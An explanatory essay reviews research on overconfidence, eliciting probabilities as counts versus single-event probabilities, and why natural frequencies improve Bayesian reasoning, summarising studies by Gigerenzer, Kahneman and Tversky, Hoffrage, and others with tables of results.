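On the general-knowledge questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points in both experiments, while the estimated scores were nearly right. On the city pairs, most or all of the overconfidence disappeared, but the students underestimated their scores by 18 and 11 points. Their estimated scores were lower than their confidence in both quizzes, but were more accurate only on the general-knowledge questions, which were harder. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) describes an earlier study by May that found errors of equal size in both directions. Students got 72% of questions about psychology right, with an average confidence of 81% and an average estimated score of 63%.

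The averages also make the students' estimates look more accurate than they were. On general knowledge in the first experiment, 44 students underestimated their score and 35 overestimated it, so many of their errors cancelled out. The average estimate hardly changed between the two quizzes, although the students did much better on the city pairs. Anyone who always guessed "about half" would have looked accurate on the hard quiz and too pessimistic on the easy one. The students in the second experiment adjusted their estimates, but by less than their scores changed.

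At the end of each experiment, the students estimated what percentage of their answers were right at each level of confidence. In the first experiment, they thought that 93% of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were right, and 89% were. The researchers had told the second group that X% of the answers given a probability of X% should be right. Even so, 67 of the 97 estimated that fewer than 100% of their "certain" answers were right. Most explained that they had been certain each time, but knew that some answers would be wrong and could not tell which.

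The gap between the students' confidence and their estimated score was smaller when they estimated their score more often. On general knowledge, the gap was 19 points when they estimated after every 50 questions and 7 points when they estimated after every two. On the city pairs, it was 16 points and 3 points. With only two answers to think about, students could easily remember how sure they had felt. Both groups gave their scores as counts, so using counts cannot by itself explain the larger gap.

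### Clues about cities and experience of quizzes

Gigerenzer and colleagues explained these results with a theory of probabilistic mental models. According to the theory, when a person is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger, she first searches her memory for a direct answer. If she recalls that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, she picks Bonn and is 100% confident.

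Otherwise she thinks of a reference class, such as all German cities, and looks for a clue that is associated with size in that class. One clue is whether a city has a team in the top football league. At the time, when only one of two large West German cities had a team, that city was the larger one in 91% of pairs. She tries the most reliable clues first and stops when one distinguishes the two cities. That clue determines both her choice and her confidence, so the football clue would make her 91% confident. If no clue helps, she guesses and says she is 50% confident.

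If the pairs are a random sample, a person who has learned how reliable the clues are will be well calibrated. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is further north (Rome is). Suppose the football clue applies to 100 pairs of cities and gets 91 of them right. If a quiz writer picked all nine exceptions and 11 ordinary pairs, a person who relied on the clue would score 55% with 91% confidence. She would look badly overconfident, although she was right about how reliable the clue is among German cities.

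She estimates her score from a different reference class, the quizzes she has taken before. She knows from experience that quizzes are tricky, so she estimates her score accurately on a typical quiz and underestimates it on randomly chosen questions, which is the pattern in the table. Gigerenzer and colleagues worked out parts of the theory only after the first experiment, but the second experiment tested those parts on new students. The theory does not imply that counts are generally more accurate than probabilities, because people can misjudge either when the cases in front of them differ from the ones they learned from.

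In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) disputed the idea that the choice of questions explains overconfidence. If it did, random sampling should remove overconfidence from hard quizzes as well as easy ones. But in a study by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky that used random pairs of American states, people were 75% confident on average about which state had more inhabitants, and only 68% of their answers were right. Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary of about 25 sets of results from randomly chosen questions, in which people were well calibrated overall. But people were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or less right, by an average of 7 points, and underconfident in all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by an average of 5 points.

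The difficulty of the questions therefore matters even when nobody has picked them to be tricky. Part of this pattern follows from defining overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, as Brenner and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the choice of questions has a large effect on how well people's confidence appears to match their accuracy. In 16 experiments, Koriat (2018) found that people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on questions that most people got right, but the reverse was true on questions that most people got wrong.

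### Giving people the same evidence for both questions

Confidence and estimated scores might differ because people answer in different forms, or because they think about different evidence. Brenner and colleagues separated these explanations by giving everyone the same evidence. First, 206 Stanford students rated their own personalities and answered 78 questions about their habits and preferences, such as whether they enjoyed gambling and whether they would rather be an accountant or a social worker. Another 39 students then saw short personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted the answers.

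Some of the 39 participants predicted the answers of one randomly chosen person with a given profile, and gave the probability that each prediction was right. The rest predicted which answer most people with that profile had chosen, and estimated the percentage who chose it. The two groups gave almost the same figures, averaging 72.1%, but only 59.6% of the predictions were right. In a version with 86 students in Tel Aviv, average confidence was 76.9% and accuracy was 56.7%, even though the five most accurate students won $20 each.

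The students seem to have judged by resemblance. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 and 0.89 with another group's opinions of which answer was more typical of each profile, but at only 0.48 and 0.55 with the real answers. Estimates from students who saw no profile and judged only how their fellow students in general would answer correlated better with the real answers, at 0.61 and 0.75. Thinking about a group of people with the same profile did not lead the students to make good use of what they knew about students as a whole.

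This is strong evidence against the idea that people stop being overconfident as soon as they think about a group. It is weaker evidence about the effect of asking for counts, because the experiment changed the question from one person to many but had both groups of participants answer on the same scale from 50% to 100%.

Price (1998), in *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, came closer to testing the wording an interviewer might use. In three experiments, college students answered 40 two-choice general-knowledge questions. Some then gave the probability that they had chosen the right answer. Others estimated how many they would get right out of 100 questions on which they felt equally sure. The students who answered in counts tended to give lower and less erratic figures, and they claimed complete certainty less often.

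Price suggests that asking for counts either reduced random error in the students' answers or encouraged them to use what they knew about frequencies. Lower estimates are an improvement if people are overconfident, but on a quiz as easy as the city pairs, where confidence was already about right, the same shift would make people underconfident. The new wording also combined two changes. It required a whole number, and it shifted the students' attention from one answer to a class of equally certain answers.

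People's plans for their own work are a more natural test than quizzes. The essay *Planning Fallacy* quotes an experiment in which students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates. Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, tested whether asking for counts would make such forecasts more realistic. Students judging real projects either gave a probability for each one or predicted how many of the set would turn out a certain way.

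The two kinds of question produced similar answers when different students answered each. Both groups were too optimistic, and neither kind of forecast predicted outcomes well. When the same students answered both, they were less optimistic in their counts than in their probabilities, but still too optimistic. Griffin and Buehler also studied general knowledge and problems in which people neglect base rates, and concluded that predictions about sets of events were no more accurate than predictions about single events.

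Perhaps people become more cautious only when they can compare the two questions. If so, replacing "how probable" with "how many" should not improve their judgements much. An interviewer could ask the doctor both questions and show her any difference, although the students who answered both were still too optimistic.

To explain why the two questions can produce different answers, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an inside view, in which a person thinks through the details of one case, from an outside view, in which she treats it as one of many similar cases. In Griffin and Tversky's example, a sportscaster compares the two teams when predicting a game, but is likely to think about his past record when predicting how many games he will get right this season. Asking for a count helps if it reminds him of that record, but in the personality experiment it gave people nothing new to consider.

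### Whether confidence in a single event can be wrong

The two sides also disagreed about whether overconfidence in single answers is an error. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. For someone who accepts only the frequency definition of probability, such as the mathematician Richard von Mises, the probability that one particular answer is right, or that one particular person will die this year, has no meaning. On this view, researchers cannot meaningfully compare people's confidence in single answers with the share of answers they get right.

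Kahneman and Tversky replied that probabilities for single events have to meet at least two standards, one of which is coherence. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its not happening has made a mistake, even if the event can happen only once. People also don't need repeated trials to see that a patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year.

The other standard is calibration, which researchers usually tell participants to aim for. Participants who are poorly calibrated have either misjudged their knowledge or used the scale wrongly. Kahneman and Tversky imagine a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident that he will recover completely, when only 75% of the patients she is that confident about do so. The patient would have good reason to be upset, and the surgeon would probably agree that something was wrong. Decisions about whether to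 have an operation, buy a share or go to court also depend on how likely people think a single event is.

Calibration can't show whether a single forecast was good. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who says he has a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. To judge such forecasts, researchers need many battles that generals said they had a 70% chance of winning, but the battles don't have to be alike in any other way.

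If probabilities express degrees of belief, the Konstanz students also broke a rule of coherence, which is that the number of right answers a person expects should equal the sum of her probabilities for the separate answers. In the first experiment, an average confidence of 67% over 50 general-knowledge questions implied about 33 right answers, but the students estimated about 25. A person can't coherently expect both. Gigerenzer is correct, though, that being 67% confident and getting 53% right violates no law of probability, because coherent beliefs can be false. The inconsistency also appeared in individual students, not just in the averages. In the second experiment, 82 of the 97 students had an average confidence in their general-knowledge answers that was higher than their estimated score. A student might have reported her most likely score instead of her expected score, but the two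 are usually close.

In his reply, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) denied having simply claimed that frequency formats make all cognitive illusions disappear. He pointed out that he had proposed and tested models that predict when frequency judgements are valid. This fairly describes the 1991 theory, which correctly predicted that students would underestimate their scores on the city pairs. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that people judge single events and frequencies differently. They described the remaining disagreement on this point as one about standards, since they thought single-event probabilities should be calibrated and Gigerenzer seemed unwilling to judge them that way.

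The drug company needs Kahneman and Tversky's standard, because it will act on the doctor's probabilities and will lose money if they are too high. But it should also heed Gigerenzer's point about the choice of questions. If it tests her calibration with surprising facts from medical history, she may look much more overconfident than she is about the drugs she normally judges.

### What "100 such cases" means for an election or a war

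Some events belong to an obvious reference class. In an experiment on weather forecasts, *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) asked 41 people to imagine 100 randomly selected days and say on how many of them Ireland would have a certain kind of weather. But a particular election or war happens only once, so somebody asked about "100 such cases" has to decide what the other 99 would be.

A person asked "how many out of 100" about an election result could think of 100 different events that she considers equally likely. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) points out that if she gives an event a probability of 80%, she should expect about 80 of 100 independent events with that probability to happen. The 100 events could include elections, football matches and court cases. She can answer this way without accepting the frequency definition of probability, and while knowing that the election is unique. But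 the count doesn't help her reach an answer, because she needs to know how likely the result is before she can choose the other events.

Or she could count real cases that resemble this one, in which case the answer depends on what she thinks counts as a resemblance. Suppose that a government is seeking re-election during a recession, against a divided opposition. In the country's past elections, the record might look like this:

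| Reference class | Elections | Won by the government | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All elections | 40 | 24 | 60 |
| Elections during a recession | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Elections during a recession, with a divided opposition | 4 | 3 | 75 |

All three counts are correct, and all describe "elections like this one". The narrowest class resembles the coming election most closely, but it contains so few elections that one different result would have changed the figure from 75 to 50 or 100. Clearer Thinking (2015), a website about decision-making, describes the same trade-off between many loosely similar cases and a few closely similar ones, and says that nobody knows the best balance. It still recommends counting similar cases because doing so often improves predictions. An interviewer who uses this method should name the reference class or ask the expert which one she used, because two experts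 who agree about all the facts may otherwise give different numbers.

People can also picture the same event happening 100 times, but their answer then depends on what they allow to vary. A general might think there is a 70% chance that the enemy's army is weak, and be sure that he will win the war if it is weak and lose if it is strong. In 100 repetitions of the actual war, the enemy's strength would be the same each time, so he would win either all 100 or none. He should answer "70" only if the question is about 100 wars in which he knows exactly as much as he does now and the enemy's strength varies to match his doubts.

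The same problem arises when the interviewer wants to know how uncertain the doctor is about the response rate. Using counters, she gave a probability of 0.55 to a rate below 30%. The interviewer can't get this figure by asking about 100 patients, because she would answer "29", her average estimate of the rate. He would have to ask her to imagine 100 new drugs that she knew as much about as this one, and to say how many would have a response rate below 30%. That question uses counts, but it is hardly easier to picture than a direct question about probability.

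### Paying people for an exact count

If several real cases are about to happen, an interviewer can use them instead of imaginary ones. Schlag and Tremewan (2020), in *Simple Belief Elicitation*, studied a payment rule for this situation. A person guesses how many times something will happen in n cases and wins a fixed prize only if the guess is exactly right. The drug company could offer the doctor a prize for naming the exact number of responders among the first 20 patients in its trial.

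She can only win the prize or not, so she should choose the number that gives her the best chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. Under the quadratic rule, her best choice can depend on her attitude to risk.

Suppose she believes that each patient will respond with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly b responders among n patients is

n! / (b!(n − b)!) × pᵇ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵇ.

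Dividing the chance of b + 1 responders by the chance of b gives

(n − b)/(b + 1) × p/(1 − p).

She should raise her guess from b to b + 1 if this ratio is greater than 1, which happens when p is greater than (b + 1)/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, she should lower her guess from b to b − 1 if p is less than b/(n + 1). If b is her best guess, her belief must therefore lie between the two limits:

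b/(n + 1) ≤ p ≤ (b + 1)/(n + 1)

If someone guesses that 14 of 20 patients will respond, their probability that any given patient will respond is between 14/21 and 15/21, or between 66.7% and 71.4%. The interviewer learns only a range, but it is less than five percentage points wide. Schlag and Tremewan show that no other payment rule for a guessed count can guarantee a narrower range. People who state probabilities usually round them to the nearest 5% anyway.

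However, the rule gives her little reason to think hard about whether to guess one patient more or fewer. If p is 0.69, a guess of 14 has a 19% chance of winning, and a guess of either 13 or 15 has a 17% chance. With a prize of €2, being off by one patient would cost her about four cents on average.

Schlag and Tremewan compared the rule with the Karni method, which economists often use because it also works for people who dislike risk. In the Karni method, a person states a probability, such as 60%, and a computer picks a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is below 60, she wins a prize when the event happens. If it is above 60, she plays a lottery for the prize with that percentage chance of winning. Honest answers give her the best chance of the prize, but many people find it hard to see why.

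In the experiment, two groups of 84 people first played a game in which option A paid €2 for certain, while option B paid €3 if their partner also chose B and nothing otherwise. One group then guessed how many of 20 other players had chosen B, and won €2 if the guess was exactly right. The other group used the Karni method to state the chance that a randomly selected player had chosen B.

| | Guessing a count | Karni method |
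|---|---|---|
| Answers of exactly one half | 5% | 27% |
| Average time to read the instructions and answer | 56 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Average distance from the share who chose B | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Players whose own choice was the best one given their stated belief | 76% | 83% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Guessing a count was quicker and easier to understand, but it did not make people more accurate about what others had chosen. Confusion seems to explain many of the answers of one half in the Karni group. Among people who got every question wrong on a short test of careful reasoning, 45% gave that answer, compared with 22% of the others. The experiment compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from counts and how much from simpler instructions. Schlag and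 Tremewan also tried a similar payment rule for quantiles, and people's answers were often inconsistent with one another.

In a second task, a computer chose between two urns at random. One held nine purple balls and one green ball, and the other held the reverse. The computer drew a ball, showed its colour and put it back. People in the count group guessed how many of 20 further draws from the same urn would match that colour, while the Karni group gave the probability that one further draw would match. More people in the count group answered correctly, but their question was easier to get right. The correct probability is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because there is a 10% chance that the ball came from the urn with only one ball of that colour. The best guess for 20 draws is 18. Someone who forgot about that chance would still correctly guess 18, but would wrongly give a probability of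 90%.

The derivation assumes that the person knows the rate and is unsure only about the separate draws, but in the urn example she does not know which urn she has. Under the formula, a guess of 18 implies a belief between 86% and 90%, which excludes the correct 82%. The doctor does not know the response rate either. If she had a Beta(1, 1) prior, every number of responders from 0 to 20 would seem equally likely to her, and 14 would be as good a guess as any. The company would then conclude that she thought the next patient had about a 69% chance of responding, when she thought the chance was 50%.

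## Natural frequencies and reasoning from evidence

Counts have worked much better in problems that give people all the numbers and ask them to combine them. The best-known example, devised by David Eddy in 1982, concerns breast cancer screening. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used roughly this version. The probability that a 40-year-old woman who attends screening has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%. If she doesn't, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6%. A woman has tested positive. How probable is it that she has cancer?

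Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer in a woman with a positive test between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is about 7.8%. He thought the physicians had confused the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive with the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

### The calculation in probabilities and in counts

Bayes' theorem compares the women who have cancer and test positive with all the women who test positive. Starting from the three probabilities, that takes five steps:

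1. Subtract 1% from 100% to find that 99% of women don't have cancer.
2. Multiply 0.01 by 0.80. The result, 0.008, is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive.
3. Multiply 0.99 by 0.096. The result, 0.095, is the share who don't have cancer but test positive.
4. Add the two shares to get 0.103, the share who test positive.
5. Divide 0.008 by 0.103 to get 0.078, or 7.8%.

Natural frequencies describe the same women as one group of 1,000. Ten of them have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 + 95 = 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

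The solver doesn't have to do the subtraction or the two multiplications because whoever wrote the problem has already done them. The 8 and the 95 reflect how rare the disease is, so the solver can ignore the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same test, with its rates still at 80% and 9.6%, would find 80 of them and give 86 false alarms, and the answer would rise to 80 out of 166, or 48%.

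Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people and remembers 8 who had both a certain symptom and a disease, and 95 who had the symptom without the disease. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only these two counts to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease.

Counts lose this advantage if someone rescales each subgroup to 100. The problem would then state that 1 of 100 women has cancer, 80 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and about 10 of 100 women without cancer test positive. A person who adds the 80 and the 10, as she could with natural frequencies, would wrongly conclude that 80 of every 90 women who test positive, or 89%, have cancer. This treats the two groups as equally large, although women without cancer outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1. To correct for that, she has to scale the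 80 down to 0.8 and compare it with about 9.5 false alarms, which requires the multiplications that natural frequencies avoid.

A phrase such as "1 out of 10" is therefore not a natural frequency by itself. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) stresses that such counts are meaningful only in relation to one another and to the size of the whole group. Disagreement over what the term means has confused medical advice. In 2011, one review concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in a medical journal called them a poor format for explaining the benefits and harms of treatment. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) attributes the contradiction to different definitions.

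### Students, doctors and managers

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. They wrote 15 problems, including the one about mammograms, and gave each student two versions of every problem, a week apart. Some versions supplied the usual three figures. Others supplied only two. In the mammogram problem, these were that 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and that 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive. As probabilities, these figures are 10.3% and 0.8%. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method.

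| | Three figures | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 46% correct | 50% correct |

The probability version with three figures produced the fewest correct answers on all 15 problems. In a second study, 15 students in Konstanz worked through 72 tasks. Some tasks gave the chances for a single person, and others described groups in percentages, as in "80% of women with breast cancer". The students solved 66 of the first kind and 60 of the second. Describing a group instead of an individual did not help when the percentages didn't show the size of each subgroup.

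Like Cosmides and Tooby's rewritten disease problem, however, the first study changed the question as well as the information. The versions with natural frequencies asked how many women in a new sample would have cancer, and left blanks for an answer in the form "__ out of __", so the information alone may not explain the 30-point gain.

Doctors improved too, though people usually quote the most favourable figure. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes interviews with 48 German doctors who had practised for 14 years on average. Each doctor worked on four diagnostic problems, two in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. One problem concerned a screening test for bowel cancer. The disease affects 0.3% of people, the test detects half of the cases, and 3% of healthy people also test positive. In natural frequencies, 30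 of 10,000 people have the disease, 15 of them test positive, and so do 300 of the others. So 15 of the 315 people who test positive have the disease, or about 5%.

On that problem, 16 of 24 doctors answered correctly with natural frequencies and only 1 of 24 with probabilities. But *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), the original report of the study, gives smaller figures for all four problems combined: 46% correct with natural frequencies and 10% with probabilities. Natural frequencies improved results on every problem, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) told their critics, but on the problem with the weakest improvement, the share of correct answers only doubled.

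The interviews suggest what the doctors found difficult. The director of a university clinic, with 32 years of experience, added the 80% detection rate to the false alarm rate and concluded that a woman with a positive mammogram had a 90% chance of cancer. He told the interviewer that this was nonsense and that she should test his daughter, who was studying medicine. When he reached the bowel cancer problem, which was in natural frequencies, he said, "But that's so easy," and solved it.

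Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, used business problems, such as how likely it is that a defective part came from a certain supplier. Participants gave correct answers 19.7% of the time with percentages and 38.8% of the time with natural frequencies. But these figures combine 181 executives with 259 undergraduate and master's students in business, so most of the participants were students.

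Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles in a 2017 meta-analysis. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that people solved, on average, 4% of problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

| Participants | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
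|---|---|---|
| 60 students, 15 problems | 16% | 46% |
| 96 medical students and new doctors, 4 problems | 18% | 57% |
| 48 doctors, 4 problems | 10% | 46% |
| The same doctors, bowel cancer problem only | 4% (1 of 24) | 67% (16 of 24) |
| 440 business students and executives, 4 problems | 20% | 39% |
| Average in the 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

Natural frequencies improve performance by about 20 points or more in every row, but overall success varies widely, probably in part because effort differs. The students in Salzburg spent more than an hour on their first 15 problems and wrote out their reasoning. People who answer a single problem in a short online survey do far worse.

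### Why most people still fail

Natural frequencies leave only one addition to do, yet three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Weber and his colleagues suspected that many of them never do the addition because they turn the counts back into probabilities first. To test this, they asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, to solve two problems and write down every calculation. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990, so the proportion of people with fresh needle marks who are addicted is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The researchers asked for a "proportion" so that students could answer with either a percentage or a pair of counts.

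Of the students who received natural frequencies, 49% calculated with probabilities anyway. Only 18% of those who received probabilities converted them into counts. What mattered was the form in which they calculated:

| Information supplied | Calculated with counts | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% correct | 9% correct |
| Probabilities | 53% correct | 13% correct |

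Weber and colleagues explain this as a mental set, a habit of applying a familiar method even when an easier one is available. German schools teach statistics mostly through probabilities, and students may think that counts are not proper mathematics.

The students chose their own method, so the ones who used counts might have been better at such problems anyway. This is less likely because the students training for the most academic type of school used counts about as often as the rest, even though they solved 50% of the problems and the rest solved 21%. But the habit of switching to probabilities can't explain all the failures in other studies. Most researchers ask for an answer in the form "__ out of __", which discourages the switch, and few of their participants have had as much mathematical training as these students.

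Confusing text is another obstacle. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 British adults, using medical problems from earlier research. The standard version of one problem contains sentences such as "12 of every 15 such women will have a positive result". The researchers rewrote these to say which group each number refers to. They also introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", to hint that the reader should add the two numbers.

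In their first experiment, with the standard wording, 3.4% of people solved a problem about diabetes when it used probabilities and 1.0% when it used natural frequencies. With new wording, 11.2% solved the natural-frequency version. The probability version was not reworded, so this experiment alone can't show how much of the gain depended on counts. In a later experiment with natural frequencies, the new wording raised the success rate from 1.5% to 27.6%. Arithmetic was not the main difficulty. In another experiment, 87% of participants solved a separate arithmetic problem, but only 21% solved the medical one, even with the better wording.

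Many participants seem not to have combined the numbers. In the first experiment, 84 of the 198 people who read the standard wording gave an answer between 1% and 2%, which is close to the correct 1.9%. Only two of them had worked it out, while 70 had repeated the base rate, usually as "100 out of 10,000". A lenient scoring rule would have counted all of these answers as correct, which is one reason to be careful when comparing percentages from different studies.

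### Adapted minds and nested sets

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave two reasons why natural frequencies help. The first is that they make the arithmetic easier. The second is that, for most of human history, people learned about risks by meeting one case after another, and percentages became common only in the 19th century. If the mind evolved ways to reason from experience, they should work on counts of cases. Psychologists who test people with probabilities and conclude that they can't reason from evidence may be making the same mistake as someone who tests a pocket calculator with Roman numerals and concludes that it can't multiply.

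Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took the evolutionary argument further, hypothesising that some of the mind's mechanisms are "designed to take frequency information as input and produce frequencies as output" (quoted in Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*). On this view, a question should both present its information and ask for its answer in counts.

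The rival explanation is that people reason well when they can see how the groups fit inside one another. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez defended it in 2001, and Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman in 2007. In the mammogram problem, the 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 103 with a positive test, who are among the 1,000 women in total. Anyone who sees this can find the answer without a special mechanism for counts. Problems stated in percentages usually hide this nesting, but they can be worded to show it.

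The two accounts agree about some experiments and disagree about others:

| Experiment | If minds are adapted to counted cases | If visible nesting is what helps |
|---|---|---|
| Counts rescaled so that the subgroups no longer fit together | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| Probabilities that show how the groups fit together | Less help than counts | As much help as counts |
| Natural frequencies given to people who are poor with numbers | Clear help | Perhaps little help, if they can't follow the structure |

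People do solve fewer problems with rescaled counts than with natural frequencies. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) reports that Charles Lewis and Gideon Keren found 30% of people solved the mammogram problem with natural frequencies and 4% with rescaled counts. In one of the experiments by Sirota and colleagues, both versions had the improved wording, and 22.7% solved the problem with natural frequencies against 4.3% with rescaled counts. These results show that using whole numbers is not enough. But they don't show which of the two accounts is right, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument was always about counts from a single group, such as a physician would build up by seeing patients.

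Girotto and Gonzalez devised a sharper test by describing one person's situation in "chances", which can be divided into subsets just as groups of people can. For example, the mammogram problem could be reworded to give a woman 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, with a positive test in 8 of those 10 chances and in 95 of the other 990. Although this format describes a single event, it helped about as much as natural frequencies.

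Defenders of the adaptation account reply that people may read chances as counts. Gary Brase tested this in 2008. Chapman and Liu (2009) report in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* that most of his participants took chances to be single-event probabilities, but a sizeable minority took them to be frequencies and solved the problem more often. Brase's result weakens Girotto and Gonzalez's evidence but does not reverse it. People who can read an ambiguous phrase as describing many cases may also be better at these problems for other reasons, although Brase later found that drawings encouraging one reading or the other also affected performance.

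Another test is to give the probabilities as two figures that both refer to the same whole group. This raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 28% among the students in Salzburg. Among Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's medical students, it raised the share from 18% to 50%, close to the 57% for natural frequencies with three figures. Much of the difficulty with probabilities therefore comes from the way the standard problem divides up the information. When both versions had two figures, more students still answered correctly with counts, 68% against 50% among the medical students. That remaining gap could reflect a mind adapted to counts, but it could also arise because it is easier to see 8 women among 103 than to see 0.8% as part of 10.3%.

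*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports experiments that pose a problem for both accounts. People reasoned better when they could handle playing-card-like materials that represented the information, whether it was given as natural frequencies or as single-event probabilities. The improvement with single-event probabilities is difficult to reconcile with the idea that only counts engage the right mechanism. The paper also reports that the improvement did not come simply from making every set and subset explicit, as the nesting account would suggest. Moving the cards may have helped people work out a structure that they would not have noticed on a printed page.

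### Mental steps and matching formats

Both accounts have to allow for plain arithmetic. Ayal and Beyth-Marom varied how many steps a problem needed while keeping all the information in natural frequencies. They gave 234 Israeli students a version of the mammogram problem in which 100 of 1,000 women test positive and 8 of these have cancer. In the easiest condition, students read that 100 women tested positive and that 92 of those 100 did not have cancer, so one subtraction gave the answer. In the hardest, they first had to work out both groups of positive tests from the negative ones:

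1. 990 women have no cancer and 898 of them test negative, so 990 − 898 = 92 are false alarms.
2. 10 women have cancer and 2 of them test negative, so 10 − 2 = 8 test positive.
3. Altogether, 8 + 92 = 100 women test positive.
4. The answer is 8 out of 100.

When the question asked for a count, 55% of students answered correctly in the one-step condition, 21% with two steps, 23% with three and 10% with four. Natural frequencies usually help by shortening the calculation, and they did not remove the difficulty when the calculation was still long.

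Ayal and Beyth-Marom then kept the number of steps at one and varied the forms of both the information and the question. In their problem, an insurance company uses a device to flag dishonest claims. It flags 200 of every 1,000 claims, and 150 of those 200 are valid, so 50 are fraudulent. In percentages, 75% of flagged claims are valid, so 25% are fraudulent. About 40 students answered each of the four versions.

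| | Asked for a count | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Information in counts | 37% correct | 20% correct |
| Information in percentages | 10% correct | 33% correct |

Counts had no general advantage here. Students did well when the question used the same format as the information and badly when they had to convert between formats, which also took them about 24 seconds longer. A group of 40 is too small to exclude a modest advantage for counts, but the pattern fits poorly with the claim that the mind can use only frequencies. The earlier result with percentages, in which people less at ease with numbers did worse when asked for counts, fits the same pattern.

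How much matching matters across the whole literature is less certain. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), a conference abstract of the meta-analysis, lists a match between problem and answer among the features that reduced the advantage of natural frequencies. Ayal and Beyth-Marom's results would suggest the opposite. As Weber and colleagues point out, few studies have tested mismatched formats directly, so the average may depend on other differences between the studies.

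The sample in the question can also differ in size from the sample in the information. If 8 of 103 women with positive tests have cancer, the same figures answer a question about another 103 women, but a question about 250 women requires a conversion. Percentages apply to a group of any size. When Ayal and Beyth-Marom asked about a sample of a different size from the one they had described, people did better if the question asked for a probability, whichever form the information took.

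### Who benefits from counts

If evolution gave everyone a mechanism for reasoning with counts, natural frequencies should help most people, whatever their schooling. Chapman and Liu gave 346 American college students two problems, one about a prenatal test and one about drunk driving. They also measured the students' numeracy, which is the ability to understand and use basic numbers and probabilities.

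| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| More numerate students, prenatal test | 1% correct | 27% correct |
| More numerate students, drunk driving | 7% correct | 31% correct |
| Less numerate students, prenatal test | 0% correct | 7% correct |
| Less numerate students, drunk driving | 1% correct | 10% correct |

Natural frequencies helped both groups, but the more numerate students gained about three times as many percentage points. In an earlier study with a similar prenatal problem, natural frequencies helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or their companions. Chapman and Liu think such differences may count against the evolutionary explanation, since evolution shapes a whole species.

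The argument is not decisive. A person who learns easily from seeing patients may still struggle to extract three numbers from a paragraph, and almost nobody solved the probability versions, so the study could not show who found them hardest. Other researchers have found that natural frequencies help even children of about ten. People also tend to reason better in experiments that show them cases one at a time than in experiments that give them written summaries. The adaptation account would predict this, and a printed count is only a summary of such experience.

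Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, examined the dispute using individual differences in thinking. A person's capacity for careful analysis should matter little if a mechanism for counts works automatically, but more if people have to work out how the sets are nested. They found that individual differences in thinking predict success, which suits the nesting account better. The finding doesn't rule out an automatic mechanism, because a person may have to read and organise the problem carefully before it can begin.

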